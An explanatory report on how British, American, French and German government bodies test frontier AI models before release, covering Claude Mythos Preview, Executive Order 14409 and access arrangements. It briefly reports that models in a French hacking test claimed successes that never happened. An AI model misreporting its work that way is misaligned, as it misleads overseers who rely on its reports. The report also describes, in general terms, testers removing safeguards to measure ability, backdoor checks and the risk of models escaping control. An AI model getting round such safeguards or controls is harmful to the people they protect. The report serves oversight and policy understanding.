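# How governments test frontier AI models before release: AI safety institutes and cyber-security agencies

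## What government AI institutes are and why they test models before release

An AI institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models. The two best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department, called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Both have examined models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic before their public release. Cyber agencies, the government bodies that protect networks and respond to attacks, now take part in this work.

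Governments want early access because a developer knows far more about its unreleased model than anyone else. The company can test the model for months, turn off its safeguards and watch its own engineers work with it. A government without early access first sees the model when the public does, and then has to deal with how people use it. In late November 2026, for example, attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though the investigation was still under way. He told a committee of MPs that more AI-assisted attacks had reached Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

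An institute only partly closes the gap, because testing a finished model shows what that model can do but reveals little about how fast the next one is coming. Two days before that hearing, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

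Developers test their own models, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) argued for outside testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), largely because independent testers have no conflict of interest and can choose which risks to look for. This argument applies equally to private testers, and it is weakened by the fact that AISI can test an unreleased model only with the developer's consent. National security is the reason specific to governments. Working out how someone might use a model to attack a power grid requires sensitive information about the likely attackers and their methods, which government testers can use in designing their tests.

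### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI's o1 was one in December 2024 but would not count as one now. AISI looks for models it expects to match or beat the best existing ones. It has taken the amount of computing used in training as a rough guide, while conceding that this could miss other risky systems.

A pre-deployment test takes place before a developer releases a model to the public. For example, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. Institutes also test models after release, because early results can become outdated if the developer connects the model to web search or other software, or if outsiders find new ways around its protections.

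Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A developer might train its model to refuse questions about making nerve agents and add a separate filter that blocks the answer if the model doesn't refuse.

Elicitation means using tools, prompts and computing time to bring out the most a model can do. A tester might give the model a command line and fifty attempts at a hacking task, whereas a casual user would ask one question in a chat window. Testers can also give the model extra training in the subject, or run it with software that returns the results of each attempt and lets it try again.

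Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, because a low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough. AISI wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach what a well-motivated attacker might get out of a model. Testers can also overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and scoring. A model that refuses every dangerous question may still have the knowledge to answer, so testers sometimes have to get past its safeguards to measure its ability, and then judge separately how well the safeguards hold.

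### The British and American institutes

Rishi Sunak's government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in mid-2023. In its first eleven weeks, the taskforce recruited an advisory board of figures from national security and machine learning, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to the AI Security Institute's timeline. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when world leaders and AI companies met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release, and that May it had just over 30 technical researchers. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has more than 100 technical staff and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

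The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, "safety" had covered misinformation from chatbots and effects on society as well as cyberattacks. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, a critical response from the AI Now Institute, a research group, took a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of AI. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, insisted that the institute's work "won't change". The evidence since then suggests he was at least partly right. In June 2026 the institute published a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, and it has also run large experiments on how chatbots persuade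 people. Neither project fits a narrow definition of security, though the new name did signal to ministers and companies which risks would come first.

The American body has had three names but has remained one organisation. President Biden's administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 3 June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the centre would keep testing models and writing guidance, but in support of light-touch regulation. Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a move from safety to "secure innovation"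 and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because the centre was to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators.

The second renaming reveals less about the centre's purpose. On 29 September 2026 Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and by 12 October the centre was called CAISSI. The new term can mislead because superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), whereas the centre tests the commercial models that companies are building now.

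NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. CAISSI must also compare American models with those of foreign rivals and look for backdoors, which are hidden ways to control a model or make it misbehave. NIST's list of the centre's publications reflects this rivalry, with several assessments of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Some of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them, so the centre tests them after release.

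The United States has most of the leading AI developers but spends far less on its institute than Britain does. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million a year. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI a further £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards, as HM Treasury announced in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), though that sum may have to last several years.

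CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026), and the head of NIST has since filled in as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November, officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others expect the centre to gain standing, and perhaps funds, from being closer to the president.

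### What an institute does

An AI institute's first job is to inform its own government. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They stressed how uncertain they were, but believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs and proposed four principles for an international agreement, including that developers be open about the risks they know of and that independent experts check how developers manage those risks. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Burnham credited his talks with the companies and with other leaders as well as the letter,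 but without an institute he would have had to rely much more heavily on what the companies chose to tell him.

The US centre runs a taskforce on testing AI for national security, which began with experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

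Institutes also warn developers of faults before release. Testers who find a way round a model's safeguards can describe the attack to the company, which can then strengthen the safeguards. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The figure comes from the annual report of AISI's own department and does not show how serious the faults were. AISI also passes its findings to national security bodies and foreign governments, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

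A third job is to improve the measurements. Two competent testers can give the same model different scores because one allowed it more computing time or marked its answers more strictly. In 2024 AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and in June 2026 it added more of the tools behind its tests. CAISSI mostly contributes written guidance. It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much better people do at a task with AI's help than without it. In an earlier document on the statistics of test scores, NIST urged testers to state what statistical model they assume.

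The last job is to work with other countries. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and to share research, access to models and staff. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together within the year, and have continued to work together since both changed their names. AISI also has partnerships with Canada, France and Australia, and Burnham has now offered AISI's expertise to governments more widely.

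Government AI institutes meet through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and dropped "Safety" in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, where they discussed testing AI agents and marked the completion of their first joint guidance for testers. Among the smaller institutes, Singapore's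 has written about testing a whole product as people use it, not just the model. Canada's argued that testers should publish their methods but withhold dangerous data and working attacks on safeguards, and France's advised testers short of time to first settle which decision a test should inform. Members do not all want the same thing from the network. NIST (2026) described CAISI's role in it as advancing measurement science and advocating "for U.S. interests", and CAISI's official duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

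### Why a test is not a certificate

AISI does not certify models as safe. In 2024 it judged the science too young for confident assurances of safety, because of the difficulty of elicitation. Testers who get a model to break into a simulated network have shown that it can, but if they fail, a more patient attacker with better tools may still succeed. Two years of further work have not solved this problem. In November 2026, AISI told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

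The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where US government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards that manufacturers must meet. An AI institute can run equivalent tests on models, but it has no agreed standard to judge the results against, and AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The lack of an agreed standard may change, as AISI is due to publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

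## Dividing the work between AI institutes and cyber-security agencies

An AI institute can find out that a model is able to break into a company's network, but repairing the network, or persuading its owner to do so, is the job of cyber agencies such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These agencies are years older than the first AI institutes. Governments have since had to decide which body should test a model's hacking ability and which should act on the result, and they have reached quite different answers.

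### Two starting points

AI institutes examine what a new model can do across several kinds of harm, from hacking to helping someone make a pathogen. Cyber agencies focus on the networks they protect, and study who will attack them, how, and what the defenders must change. AI matters to these agencies mainly as a tool that attackers and defenders can both use. The NCSC kept to this remit in its assessment of AI's effect on cyber threats up to 2027. The assessment covers the use of AI to break into computer systems and leaves out influence operations, which are closer to AISI's work on persuasion.

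Cyber agencies learn much of what they know from dealing with real attacks. Vincent Strubel, who runs the French cyber agency ANSSI, told members of parliament in May 2026 that his staff handle about 1,360 incidents a year (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Vincent Strubel*, 2026). The largest response took 2,500 days of work, equal to twenty people working full time for six months. Strubel also said that data thefts rose by about 50% between 2024 and 2025, partly because criminals find them simpler than ransomware attacks, in which the attacker locks up a victim's files and demands payment. Testing a model can't reveal such trends, but they affect which tests are worth running. If criminals are moving towards plain theft, a model that speeds up theft may be a more immediate danger than one that writes better ransomware.

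The table compares the two kinds of body.

| | AI institute | Cyber agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Usually a government decision plus voluntary agreements with developers. AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. | Often has legal powers over networks. CISA issues binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and Germany's BSI can enforce information-security rules. |
| **Expertise** | Machine learning, elicitation, and specialists in several kinds of harm. | Attackers' methods, software flaws, and responding to incidents. |
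| **Secrecy** | Publishes many results but holds back dangerous details and developers' secrets. | Publishes advice but keeps much of its knowledge of attackers secret, especially where it belongs to an intelligence service. |
| **Audience** | Ministers, AI developers and other testers. | The people who run networks in government, business and public services. |

Some bodies are hard to classify because they are intelligence agencies or part of one. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects military and other sensitive government networks, but it also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence. The NCSC's own job is defence, but it is part of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA.

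### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Governments had to use these arrangements in April 2026. *Mythos And AI Hacking* (Vickers, 2026) reports that on 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it called "strikingly capable at computer security tasks", and said it would not release the model to the public. The model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than defenders could fix them.

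Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. The Star's *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026) reported that Anthropic had invited major technology companies and cyber-security vendors. About twelve American companies were named at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, according to the consultancy Forvis Mazars' *Claude Mythos*. By June the preview had reached about 150 organisations working in cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

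A restricted release like this provides extra time only until another developer builds a similar model. Its benefit also depends on who gets access. A company that writes an operating system can repair it for all its users, so giving that company early access protects far more people than giving it to one bank. But a bank also runs its own software, which no outside supplier will check. On 17 April, ten days after the announcement, Anthropic said it would extend access to British banks. The German government had no access at first, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*.

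Anthropic made these choices itself. Most of the informed observers Vickers consulted thought its restraint was partly responsibility and partly good marketing. Even if its motives were entirely good, a private company was deciding which countries and industries could start repairing their systems first. The American government later claimed a say in that decision.

### Britain: from a test result to advice

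The British government divided the work much as the table suggests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview and reported that it was the first model to complete the institute's simulated takeover of a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulated networks had no active defenders. It referred readers to the NCSC for advice on how to respond.

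On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the technology secretary and the security minister shared the result with business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They also cited AISI's estimate that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with an earlier figure of eight months.

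The advice in the letter was almost all about existing schemes. Kendall and Jarvis asked company boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, to get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government scheme covering basics such as software updates and passwords, and to sign up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which tells organisations about possible attacks. They wrote that the right steps against AI-driven attacks were the same as those against traditional ones. AISI's test therefore made the advice more urgent but hardly changed its content. The advice suits the threat AISI had measured, a model that breaks into weakly defended systems, because basic security measures make those systems harder to attack. It would help less against a model that could find new flaws in fully updated software.

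About a week after the ministers' letter, Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the same evaluation. Ofcom told them that Mythos was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, whereas Kendall and Jarvis had written "substantially". There was some support for both descriptions, since AISI had reported continued improvement on separate hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on long attacks with many steps. An operator who read both letters could have been unsure how worried to be. The ministers also left out AISI's warning that the simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. AISI had published its evaluation, so anyone who noticed the difference between the letters could check them against it.

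The NCSC has also worked on the use of AI in cyber defence. It and AISI wrote joint guidance on the subject, which AISI introduced in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. The guidance covers, among other things, how defenders can use AI to strengthen their systems and detect threats. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that frontier models would make software flaws easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit, but thought the longer-term effect could be good if software suppliers used such tools well, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

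At a conference in April, Jarvis called on AI companies to help build defences that could find and fix weaknesses by themselves, according to Health Tech World's *AI companies urged to work with UK government on national cyber defence* (2026). The NCSC has since started a project called Cyber Shield with AISI's parent department. According to Futurescot, the plan is for "red" AI agents to search for weaknesses in British systems while "blue" agents defend them in real time. Some of the technology still needs research, including AI that network owners could trust to change their systems safely. Judging whether an AI agent deserves that trust is closer to AISI's expertise than to the NCSC's, so the NCSC may need AISI's help with those judgments as well as its warnings about attackers.

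### The American response before June

The first American response was less public. The NSA had early access to Mythos, according to it-sa 365 (2026), a German security-industry site citing the magazine Der Spiegel. If so, this was odd, because the government had declared Anthropic a security risk after the company refused to let its AI be used in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance in the United States. The NSA is part of the defence department, which was in dispute with Anthropic.

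CyberScoop's *Here's how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK* compared reactions in the two countries. It drew on AISI's evaluation for Britain and a report from former senior cyber officials for the United States. It included nothing comparable from serving officials at CISA or the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI. They may still have been active, since much of their work with companies is confidential. But the article gave American hospitals and banks no official public US assessment comparable to AISI's.

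The White House settled on a formal arrangement two months after Anthropic's announcement. President Trump was due to sign an earlier version in May but rejected it hours before the ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Breaking Defense, that version would have given the government 90 days with a model before release. The final order cut this to 30. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led opposition to the earlier version, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

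### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the White House published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 2 covers protecting networks, and section 3 covers testing and early access.

**The classified benchmark.** Section 3(a) of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no guarantee of seeing its own result. The White House summary issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, described a process against which companies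 "may assess their models". A company would presumably need access to at least part of the classified material to do that.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not count as a covered frontier model.

**The NSA director's decision.** The same clause leaves the determination to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other defence officials as appropriate. The wording is slightly ambiguous because, read literally, it has the director determine the threshold, while a separate clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it. Commentators have generally taken the director's power to cover individual models as well. In a critical analysis of the order, Tech Policy Press wrote that the director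 makes the final call on whether a given model meets the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stressed that this decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

Developers can refuse to hand over access, but they can't refuse the label, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, pointed out in written remarks quoted by Breaking Defense. For now the label imposes no duty on a company that refuses access, though customers, insurers and foreign governments might take notice of it. The order's final section also rules out any new right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer couldn't rely on the order to challenge its label.

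Section 3(b) called for a voluntary framework, which the government has not published. Under it, a developer can give the government a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these organisations together, and they receive the model early so that they can strengthen important systems. The scheme closely resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government now helps to pick the members.

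The order puts the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though press accounts often described them as a period before public release. A developer could therefore give the model to the government for 30 days, then to the partners for some further time, and then to the public. The order sets no minimum for either stage, so "up to 30 days" could mean a week, and a company could release the model to everyone the day after its partners received it. The scheme's protection depends on these intervals, because a bank or a hospital supplier needs time to repair the flaws it finds.

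The order also leaves the details of the developer's protection to the framework. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security and use, but the order does not specify them. The requirements on use matter because a model capable enough to receive the label is also a valuable hacking tool for the agency that holds it.

Section 2(c) of the order gives CISA defensive tasks that apply whether or not any developer shares a model. It gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives and other guidance to speed up the protection of civilian federal networks. CISA must also expand programmes that provide AI-based defensive tools, and help other organisations get such tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order's examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A scheme like Glasswing could easily miss these organisations, because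 they rarely have the staff to search their own software for flaws.

**The Treasury's tasks.** Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the repairs. This is useful because several companies running the same model on the same software will find many of the same flaws, and the programmers who maintain that software could easily get more duplicate reports than they can handle. Giving the lead to the Treasury is surprising, as its main experience of cyber security is with banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money to run the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

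Section 3 of the order gives the Commerce Department a consultative role: the three lead agencies must consult the director of NIST, which is part of the department, on the benchmark and the framework. The NSA director doesn't have to consult NIST on the determination itself, and the order doesn't mention the department's AI testing centre. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, and the centre is still officially responsible for leading unclassified tests of models' hacking abilities. A developer may therefore deal with two federal testers: the Commerce centre, which works openly, and the NSA, which uses a secret benchmark and is the only one that can attach the label.

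Under Section 3(c), the section cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, though Congress could still create a licence by law. The administration has also been much firmer in at least one case, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, as the Congressional Research Service noted in July.

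The remaining clauses direct the defence department and the committee responsible for national security systems to prioritise protecting their own networks, look for grant money for AI tools that find flaws, and hire more specialists. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The Congressional Research Service warned that large developers might refuse to take part in the scheme, that the criteria might cover too few models, and that the review might be too short to find the danger. It also warned that gathering sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems would make those systems an attractive target. Refusal to take part seems the most serious of these problems, since a developer that expects an unfavourable result has the strongest reason to stay away. Choosing trusted partners jointly with the government may give developers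 some reason to take part, because a company that already planned a restricted release would get the government's help in running it.

### France: the cyber agency inside the institute

France's cyber-security agency, ANSSI, is a member of its AI institute, the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence (INESIA). INESIA opened on 31 January 2025 with four members, according to LNE (2025). The other three are the computer science institute Inria; PEReN, a government team of experts on digital regulation; and LNE, the national testing laboratory, which has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, which also oversees ANSSI, steers INESIA with the economy ministry's directorate for business.

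INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, nearly two years after it opened. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presented it as a French attempt to gain influence in AI security while the country lags far behind the United States and China in building models. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes the work as covering hacking, AI agents, sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and the way models respond to political narratives. INESIA therefore has the wide remit of an AI institute, and a cyber agency supplies much of the expertise for one part of it.

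ANSSI, Inria and PEReN wrote the hacking report together. According to Boero (2026), in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*, they had AI models look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, and try to take over the ventilation fans in a replica of a road tunnel. The models did some impressive work but also claimed successes that never happened. The tunnel is an example of what a cyber agency can bring to a test, since ANSSI's job includes protecting infrastructure of vital importance and its staff have good reason to ask what would happen if an attacker controlled the fans during a fire.

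ANSSI's own staff bring the findings back to the agency, so no formal handover is needed. INESIA's work informs the government's security recommendations, including those on deploying AI agents, and supports the application of the EU's AI Act. For 2027, the institute plans to improve its methods, develop French expertise in attacking AI systems to test them, and work more closely with foreign institutes. This arrangement carries a risk because the four members each have other duties. A large cyberattack could draw ANSSI's specialists away from testing models just when the government most wanted to know what the latest model could do.

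### Germany: from the BSI to a new institute

Germany relied on its cyber agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), until this year. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said her agency had learned about the model by talking to its developers but had not been able to test it. German banks discussed the risks with the authorities, including the central bank and the financial regulator, BaFin. BaFin told financial firms to be ready to deal quickly with newly discovered flaws. The advice was sensible, but the German authorities were relying on Anthropic's account and other governments' findings.

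The German technology industry used the episode to argue for a dedicated institute. Its association Bitkom complained in *Deutsches AI Security Institut* (2026) that the federal government did not know in enough detail what frontier models could do. On 8 June the National Security Council decided to set up an institute. AISI Deutschland opened in Berlin at the end of August, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). In its first phase it draws on two existing agencies. The BSI handles cyber security, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, covers safety more broadly. Their early work concentrates on hacking and, increasingly, on the risk of losing control of powerful systems.

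Both agencies behind the institute are regulators, though the institute itself is not. Under the German law that applies the EU's AI Act, the Federal Network Agency is the main national enforcer. BSI (2026) told the Bundestag that it would alert the responsible authorities to suspected security weaknesses in high-risk AI systems and draw up binding technical tests with the Federal Network Agency. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) explain why this could discourage developers from working with the institute. A company might lend the institute an unreleased model in confidence, and the Federal Network Agency might then use what it learned to ask the European Commission to act against the company.

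Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute could share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing about a particular developer. This would reassure companies. But if the institute found that an unreleased model was unusually good at attacking the control systems of German water companies, the BSI would want to know which model it was and when it was coming out. A general warning about AI and water companies would be much less useful. A better rule might let the BSI's defenders see the details but forbid the use of those details in enforcement.

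Pralle and colleagues also propose making the institute a company owned by the federal government, which could pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants earn and move money between projects more freely. Germany has a working institute, but by late summer the government had not chosen its legal form, settled its full remit or its place between the cyber agency and the regulators, or decided where its second phase would be based.

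### Which body should run the hacking tests?

The best argument for having a cyber agency test models is that it knows what attackers can already do. Suppose a model learns a technique for breaking into industrial control systems. If hostile intelligence services have used that technique for years, the model adds little to their power, though it may add a great deal to a criminal gang's. If nobody has used it before, the model is far more dangerous. A tester without access to intelligence might give both cases the same score. An agency's secret tests are also harder to cheat on, because a developer can't train its model to do badly on tasks the developer has never seen.

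A cyber agency can also act on test results. CISA can order federal agencies to repair their systems, and the NCSC already has a warning service and a certification scheme that companies use. British businesses heard about AISI's evaluation of Mythos largely as a reason to follow NCSC advice. These powers and services are a good reason to give a cyber agency the results promptly, but they don't show that it has to run the tests, and the British experience suggests that it needn't.

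An AI institute has the advantage of studying several kinds of risk. The abilities that make a model good at hacking, such as planning over many steps and recovering from mistakes, also matter for other risks, including whether the model could escape its developers' control. Testers who learn to draw out these abilities in one field can use the same skills in another. France and Germany have both put hacking alongside other risks in their institutes, while the American order separates it from them.

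Openness is another advantage. AISI published its results, its doubts about them and an outline of its tasks, so outsiders can challenge its conclusions. Even the developer may not learn why its model crossed the threshold on the NSA's benchmark. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing details of the most dangerous tests would help attackers. But the government could publish more than it has, such as how many models it has labelled and how long each review took, without revealing any test questions.

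A strong model might find many software flaws during a 30-day test. The NSA would have a reason to report them through the Treasury's clearinghouse, but also a reason to keep some for itself, because an intelligence agency can use an unrepaired flaw in foreign software to read its users' messages until the supplier fixes it. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum that, according to the Congressional Research Service, directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA will therefore be judging models that it and its sister agencies also want to use. This doesn't show that the NSA has misused its access, but outsiders would have little chance of finding out because the process is classified.

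Other countries have reduced this conflict in different ways. Strubel told the French parliament that France clearly separates offensive from defensive cyber work while coordinating the two, with ANSSI on the defensive side. Britain has not fully separated them, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, but AISI is in a different department and can publish findings under its own name. An AI institute does not break into foreign networks, so it has less to gain from keeping a flaw secret.

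On balance, the better division is for an AI institute to run the tests and publish what it safely can, while the cyber agency uses its secret knowledge to help design them and tells defenders what to do. Britain comes closest to this. Unlike Britain, the American order sets a level of hacking ability at which the government, and then selected defenders, get a model early. The White House could keep that step and still correct some of the imbalance by requiring the NSA director to consult the Commerce Department's testing centre before labelling a model, and to publish a short unclassified reason afterwards.

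## Getting access to an unreleased model

No law in Britain or the United States makes a developer hand over an unreleased model for testing, so AISI and the American centre depend on companies' consent. Companies that agree get free testing from people who know about weapons and hostile intelligence services, and can tell customers that a government has examined the model. Their cooperation may also make lawmakers less keen to make testing compulsory. Because testing is voluntary, companies also have a large say in which version they send, how long before release they send it, and what the testers may see.

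### The agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what two parties intend to do but usually is not legally binding. The memoranda provided for early access to major new models and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

The Trump administration kept these agreements but changed their terms. On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, as reported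 in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

The agreements cover shared research and testing before and after release. Specialists from other parts of government can take part. Testing can happen in classified environments, which are computer systems cleared for secret material, so testers can ask questions that are themselves secret.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total includes work done after release, so the number of pre-deployment tests can't be determined from it. NIST's announcement specifies no minimum testing time and no penalty for a company that withholds a model from testing, but it describes CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI.

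Britain's arrangements for access are looser. The leading developers have voluntarily let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test their models, as Stan explained in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). AISI says it signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

AISI's size helps it get access to models, because a developer has more to gain from lending a model to a large team of specialists than to a new institute with a handful of staff. Stan cites Bloomberg's description of AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. In May 2024, AISI announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work more closely with its American counterpart. The two institutes have agreed to share access to models, but they still need the developer's cooperation, and the agreement didn't prevent the dispute of September 2026.

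### From the chat window to the weights

The most limited form of access is the ordinary interface, either the chat window or the paid API that other companies use to build products on the model. The tester uses the model as a customer would, with its refusal training, its filters and the developer's monitoring all in place. This is the right way to find out what the public could do with the model on the day of release, and whether an attacker could talk it out of a refusal. It works poorly for measuring ability, because refusals hide what the model can do.

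Ordinary access places little burden on the developer. The tester may have more to lose, since every question passes through the company's servers, and a company that keeps records of the questions could learn what the secret tests contain. The tester can ask the company to delete the records, but then has to trust that it did.

The next level of access is a version with reduced or removed safeguards. A developer can switch off the classifiers, which are separate filters that scan requests and answers, or supply a version of the model not trained to refuse. Switching off the classifiers leaves the model itself unchanged, but a version with different training may differ from the public one in other ways, so testers need to check that its abilities are similar.

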